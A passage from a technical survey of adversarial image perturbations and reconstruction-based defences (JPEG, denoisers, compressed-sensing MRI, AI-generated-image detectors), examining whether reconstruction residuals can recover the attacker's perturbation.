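A restored label shows that the reconstruction weakened the perturbation's effect on the classifier, but not by how much. If the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the correct one, removing a quarter of the effect could be enough to reverse their order, and the residual may then miss most of the perturbation.

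A defence can restore the original label without reconstructing the image. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack the adversarial image again, pushing it away from its current label until the label changes. This often brings back the original label because many attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels. They expect more difficulty with black-box attacks that end far from the boundary, and with attacks that target a label to which the classifier gives a very low probability. The second change need not resemble the first, and in the similar test by Gong and colleagues, it was a worse estimate of the original perturbation than a guess of zero.

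### Early defences

JPEG compression was one of the first reconstructions researchers tried as a defence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) starts from the observation that most classifiers are trained on JPEG photographs. A perturbed image is unlikely to be one that JPEG could have produced, so compressing it again might remove part of the perturbation. Recompression often worked against small FGSM perturbations but failed against larger ones.

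*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG with several other methods. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps by total variation minimisation, much like compressed-sensing reconstruction. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small pieces of clean photographs. The best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the defence, and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues thought the defences were strong because they are random and have no usable gradient, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate a way around them.

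*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later circumvented all of these transformations. A rough approximation of a reconstruction's gradient is often good enough for an attack, and averaging over many random choices deals with the randomness.

A defence can score well without removing much of the perturbation, so a high score does not show that the residual contains it. In *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018) rebuild images from a small set of learned patterns, typically 64. They give two reasons why this works against gradient-based attacks: the gradient of their reconstruction is hard to compute, and the smooth patterns cannot represent high-frequency perturbations. Only the second reason suggests that the perturbation would end up in a residual, and accuracy under attack does not show how much each effect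 contributed.

### A detector based on compression

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, used the partial success of compression to build a detector. They compress images with JPEG2000, a wavelet-based successor to JPEG, rather than fitting a sparse image to a sample of pixels as the title suggests. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000 restored more accuracy than JPEG against FGSM and its iterated version, especially at high compression.

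The detector has two copies of a classifier. One takes ordinary images, and the other takes compressed images and has had extra training on them. It checks a new image in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the image with harmless random noise and runs them through both networks.
2. For each network, it compares the values in the last layer before the labels with a stored profile of every class. This gives one distance per class.
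3. It measures how far apart the two networks' lists of distances are.
4. If the result is above a threshold, it marks the image as adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, when FGSM changed pixels by about 5 grey levels, the ordinary network classified 62.72% of the attacked images correctly and the network for compressed images classified 81.59% correctly. The corresponding figures were 53.92% and 71.82% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 51.65% and 67.44% on a 50-class ImageNet subset.

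Compression may not account for all of this improvement. The extra training changed the second network's weights, and a perturbation made for one network is often less effective on another. If the attack targeted the ordinary network, as seems likely, the second network might have done better even without compression. Testing it on uncompressed attacked images would show how much better. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the ordinary network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 91.39% in the text and 85.63% in a table.

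The detector flagged nearly all of the attacked images, and the next table gives the percentages. Elastic Net is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack but favours perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm, and JSMA changes a few influential pixels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Square | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
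| DeepFool | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Elastic Net | 98.9 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| JSMA | 98.6 | 98.1 | 97.0 |

These rates are impressive for such varied attacks, but the false-alarm rate is less informative. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold high enough for every clean image to pass, so the absence of false alarms does not show how the detector would perform on new images. They also chose the threshold to give good results on attacked images, so it relies on a little knowledge of the attacks. The clean images were unaltered, so it is unclear how often the detector would flag a photograph that is merely noisy or badly compressed.

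The detector flagged all the CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, although the ordinary network still labelled more than 60% of them correctly. This suggests that the detector responds to altered images in general, which could be useful in forensics, where failed attacks are also worth knowing about. But it computes a single number from two networks' internal values and no residual in pixels. It shows that compression consistently changes the networks' response to an attacked image, which could happen whether the JPEG2000 residual estimates the perturbation well or very poorly.

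Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that misleads both networks in the same way, and the detection rates in the table do not measure how hard that would be.

Other detectors use the residual itself. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) treats network traffic as images. An autoencoder reconstructs each image, and the detector calculates what share of the absolute residual lies in the columns that record the time between packets. The residual was strongly concentrated in those columns for attacked traffic but spread out for clean traffic.

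This is better evidence that a residual can locate a perturbation, because the researchers knew where the attack had made its changes. But they chose the columns because one known attack, PANDA, alters only those. They suggest also monitoring other parts of the packet, which would make the detector less dependent on PANDA. Even then, a score based on location does not require the residual to have the right size or sign at any point.

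### When common transformations fail

The 2025 study by Peng and colleagues, on networks that mark the edited parts of a photograph, is much less encouraging about simple reconstructions. Like JPEG, resizing, added random noise and median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) gave almost no benefit against FGSM and a moderate one against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Even with the moderate benefit against Carlini-Wagner, the networks did far worse than on images without adversarial noise.

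The difference from the CIFAR-10 figures probably comes more from the task than from the perturbations. A classifier can recognise a horse without the fine detail that a network needs to detect edits. Peng and colleagues also applied the transformations to existing networks, whereas Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas trained theirs further on compressed images. Whether a defence fails or succeeds is therefore not a good measure of the residual.

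Peng and colleagues then reduced 500 pairs of forged images, with and without adversarial noise, to points in three dimensions. The two groups were almost indistinguishable when the points represented raw pixel values, but separated clearly when they represented the network's internal values. Peng and colleagues concluded that pixel values do not reflect the noise well. This is expected for whole images, because two photographs differ by far more than a few grey levels. The result is weak evidence about residuals, because subtracting a reconstruction is meant to remove those differences between photographs.

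Their own solution is a network that adds a "defensive perturbation" to the attacked image. They trained it first to restore the internal values that the forged image produced before the attack, and then to recover the correct map of edited regions. Neither goal requires the defensive perturbation to be the negative of the attacker's, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of δ.

### Low-frequency perturbations

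According to *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020), most frequency-based defences assume that high frequencies contribute more to the perturbation. An attacker can make this assumption false by restricting the perturbation to low frequencies.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) confined the Carlini-Wagner attack to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves one sixty-fourth of the coefficients. The attack still fooled a ResNet50 on every image, and the typical change per pixel value rose only from about 1.3 to 2.1 grey levels. When they allowed only the lowest thirty-second in each direction, the success rate fell to 56%.

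They also ran a black-box attack on a classifier protected by JPEG at quality 75. The ordinary version of the attack, which draws its random changes from all frequencies, made no progress in reducing the perturbation to an inconspicuous size. The low-frequency version reduced it to a mean squared error of about 0.001, or roughly 8 grey levels, after 30,000 queries. It did the same against a defence that stored each colour value in only 3 bits. The attack used no knowledge of the transformation in either case.

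The JPEG calculation shows that such a perturbation leaves almost no information in the residual about what the attacker did. Suppose a perturbation of a grey image has a typical size of 8 levels and uses the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, the widest range in their search. It then occupies about four of the 64 positions in a JPEG block. Energy that random signs would have spread over 64 coefficients is now in four, so their typical size is 32 instead of 8. The quantization steps for those positions at quality 75 are only 6 to 8, so JPEG keeps nearly all of the perturbation and leaves a remainder of at most 4 per coefficient in the residual.

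Trained denoisers can also fail against low-frequency perturbations. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested the four best defences from the NIPS 2017 competition, each of which processes the image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The winner used the denoiser by Liao and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues made their perturbations for the classifier alone, yet the low-frequency ones succeeded as often with the winning denoiser as without it.

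The denoiser was trained on FGSM and an iterated version of it, so low-frequency perturbations were unfamiliar. It may have left them in the image, so they would be missing from the residual. Alternatively, it may have removed part of them and added equally harmful errors. Sharma and colleagues measured only labels, so either is possible.

Two of their other findings limit this result. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it, and its success rate against an adversarially trained classifier fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. A 32-by-32 image has few frequencies, which leaves less room for a perturbation confined to the low ones. On ImageNet, low-frequency perturbations with the competition's budget of 16/255 were visible to people. A perturbation that does not appear in the residual may therefore appear as smooth blotches in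 the attacked image, at least at budgets this large.

### Images made to survive JPEG

Some people design adversarial images to survive compression, sometimes for good reasons. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) is about protecting people from face recognition they have not agreed to. Websites usually compress uploaded photographs, so a protective perturbation is useless if JPEG compression cancels it.

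The paper describes two approaches. The first includes an approximation of JPEG when computing the perturbation, but this ties the result to a particular quality setting, so an image prepared for quality 50 can fail at quality 75. The second avoids this problem by keeping the perturbation at low frequencies.

An adversarial image survives JPEG compression if enough of the perturbation remains to mislead the classifier. The part that JPEG removes can still end up in the residual, perhaps in a recognisable form. For instance, if compression removes half of a perturbation and the other half still fools the classifier, the defence has failed, but the residual contains the removed half for the investigator to study. Only a perturbation that JPEG keeps almost entirely, such as a strong low-frequency one, leaves the residual nearly empty.

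### An attack that allows for the denoiser

Gong and colleagues tested their trained system, CDD-RED, against an attacker who has a copy of the denoiser. The attacker used PGD with ε = 20/255 to find images that would still fool the classifier after denoising. The table compares the result with the main test and another test with the same ε. That other test used PGD without accounting for the denoiser, and its targets were "smoothed" classifiers, which take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image.

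| Measure | Main test | Smoothed classifiers | Attacker has the denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel error | 13.04 | 15.89 | 12.24 |
| Benign agreement | 85.71% | 76.10% | 36.29% |
| Adversarial agreement | 80.43% | 61.54% | 57.11% |

CDD-RED restored labels poorly, with benign agreement falling to 36.29%. The large budget alone does not explain this, because agreement was 76.10% for the smoothed classifiers with the same budget, though the comparison is rough since the victim models differed. Plain denoising and denoised smoothing did worse, at 33.20% and 27.27%.

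The estimate of the perturbation seems to have degraded less. Adversarial agreement was 57.11%, not far below the 61.54% for an attack that did not take the denoiser into account, and the pixel error, 12.24, was lower than in the main test. Gong and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations, but a budget of 20/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to about 30 on a 224-by-224 colour image. If PGD used about 62% of its budget, as in Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, the size would be around 19. The error would then be about two thirds of the perturbation's size, so the residual would still be a better estimate than zero.

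This is plausible because the attacker was not trying to spoil the estimate. An attack on the label succeeds if the perturbation left after denoising, however small, causes a misclassification. An attacker who wanted to mislead an investigator would aim for a residual that is wrong in as many pixels as possible, or one that resembles that of a different attack. Gong and colleagues did not test such an attack.

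### Perturbations that exploit the reconstruction

In medical imaging, a perturbation can target the reconstruction itself. An MRI scanner measures the frequencies of an image, and compressed sensing speeds up scans by reconstructing the image from only some of them. In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) looked for small measurement errors that would produce a large error in one spot of the reconstructed image. They tested total variation reconstruction on 50 artificial images of ellipses.

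The errors typically appeared as isolated bright spikes, which the reconstruction had enlarged from weaker spikes already present in the perturbation. The table gives the average enlargement across the images for noise levels from 0.5% to 10%.

| Frequencies kept | Total divided by number kept | Average enlargement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 9.4 | 8.1–9.8 |
| 17% | 6.0 | 5.6–6.9 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 3.0–3.6 |

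The enlargement roughly equals the total number of frequencies divided by the number kept, and Alaifari and colleagues proved why for an idealised case. They assume the method can exactly recover a sparse image, both as it is and with one extra bright pixel of height 1. Keeping only m of that pixel's n frequencies and converting them back into an image gives a blurred spike no higher than m/n. The blurred spike is identical to the full spike at the kept frequencies, so the method cannot tell them apart and returns the full spike, which is sparser. The enlargement is therefore at least n/m. It is possible because the method can recover sparse images exactly from few measurements, the property that makes compressed sensing attractive.

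Suppose the reconstruction keeps one sixth of the frequencies and the attacker adds a blurred spike that peaks at 8 grey levels. The reconstruction then has a spike of 48 levels, so the residual at that pixel is 8 − 48 = −40. This estimate has the wrong sign and five times the magnitude of the true perturbation, which makes it far less accurate than assuming no perturbation.

Peck and Goossens also keep a random selection of frequencies, so their reconstruction could be vulnerable in this way. Nicholson and Emanuele sample pixels instead, but similar reasoning applies. If an attacker added a faint wave pattern only at the sampled pixels, the sparse fit would tend to extend the wave across the whole image. The residual would then be close to zero at the pixels the attacker changed and show an inverted wave at the rest.

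Both examples require the attacker to know which frequencies or pixels the reconstruction will use. In the MRI experiments, the selection was fixed. If an investigator instead draws a new random sample after receiving the image, the attacker can't know the selection in advance, which should make such precise attacks much harder.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Reconstruction residuals are also used to detect AI-generated images, and attackers have more reason to target this use. Some detectors pass an image through a generator, or part of one, and measure the reconstruction error, which is usually smaller for generated images than for real photographs.

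In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, testing a version of each for four image generators. With full access and ε = 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of all twelve to nearly 0%. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing, and the detectors tended to put every picture in the same category.

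To explain this, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the perturbation changed the residual relative to the residual's original size. For DIRE, this ratio averaged about 0.9. The reconstruction errors that distinguish real from generated pictures are small, and the perturbation changed them by almost their own size.

These detectors look for the image's own reconstruction error, and the attack interferes with that measurement. Someone trying to recover the perturbation is looking for the attack instead, so the image's reconstruction error is leakage. A large change in the residual need not resemble δ, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the reconstruction. The residual may mostly contain the resulting change in the reconstruction.

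Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) show in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can use imperceptible perturbations to increase the distance between a generated image and its reconstruction, so that detectors classify it as a real photograph. A large residual is therefore not proof of a large perturbation. The attacks still significantly reduced detection when the images also underwent degradation typical of everyday use.

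Jiang and colleagues tested two standard defences. The first, cleaning the image with a diffusion model before running the detector, left accuracy under attack near 50% in most settings. It also lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it removed the faint errors that the detectors need. The second, adversarial training, failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.4%. It partly worked for LaRE², which reached 90.3% on images from the generator FLUX but only 23.1–38.5% on images from the other generators. Even before this training, perturbations changed LaRE²'s residuals less than DIRE's, with the smallest changes for FLUX images.

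### Can changing the reconstruction help?

Results against attackers with full knowledge could be too pessimistic for many forensic investigations. An attacker may be able to study a defence because it has to be in place before the attack, whereas an investigator does the reconstruction afterwards, in private, and the attacker may not expect anyone to compute a residual.

An attacker can defeat a residual-based estimate without meaning to. The low-frequency black-box attack by Guo and colleagues needed a median of 1,128 queries to the classifier, compared with 4,020 for the ordinary version. An attacker might choose it simply to save queries, and the perturbation would still be mostly absent from a JPEG residual.

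Randomness is another possible answer, but it has worked poorly in defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attacker with enough computing power can prepare for many random transformations at once, reducing the accuracy of such defences to 0%. Random resizing also failed to stop the low-frequency attacks on the competition defences. However, these failures concern labels rather than residuals. An attack that works on average over many reconstructions need not produce the same misleading residual in each, and an investigator can compare as many as they like.

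Using several different reconstructions looks more promising, although the results are mixed. Alaifari and colleagues gave perturbations designed for total variation to two neural networks, which produced good pictures without visible errors. Comparing the two kinds of reconstruction would therefore have revealed a spike that appeared only in the total variation reconstruction. But a perturbation designed for one of the networks caused similar errors in all three reconstructions, with the worst in the total variation one. The attacks on detectors of AI-generated images also transferred between methods, which Demchenko and colleagues attribute to the principle the detectors share.

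Compressing at several JPEG qualities is an easy version of the same idea, since adversarial images prepared for one quality can fail to fool the classifier at another. It would not help much with low-frequency perturbations, which JPEG keeps at any moderate quality. To handle those, Gupta and colleagues described the perturbation in frequency coefficients instead of pixels, so their method does not assume that the perturbation is high-frequency. They reported high classification accuracy against five white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these experiments measured whether combining reconstructions brings the residual closer to the true perturbation.

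### Deployed systems

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also attacked a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for an uploaded picture. In their example, the top label for a photograph of a dog changed from "dog breed" to "close-up", with no visible difference in the image. The low-frequency attack's perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the ordinary version had not found a small enough one after 8,000. This shows that low-frequency attacks work on a real service whose internals the attacker cannot see, but the researchers ran the test themselves and did not try to recover the perturbation from the attacked image.

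In the other experiments on adversarial images described here, researchers also made the perturbations themselves, and none of them computed a residual for an attack found in the wild. Real cases would be harder, partly because a website may have resized and compressed the image after the attack, altering the perturbation before the investigator saw it. Also, unless the original photograph turned up, the investigator would have no true perturbation to compare with the residual.
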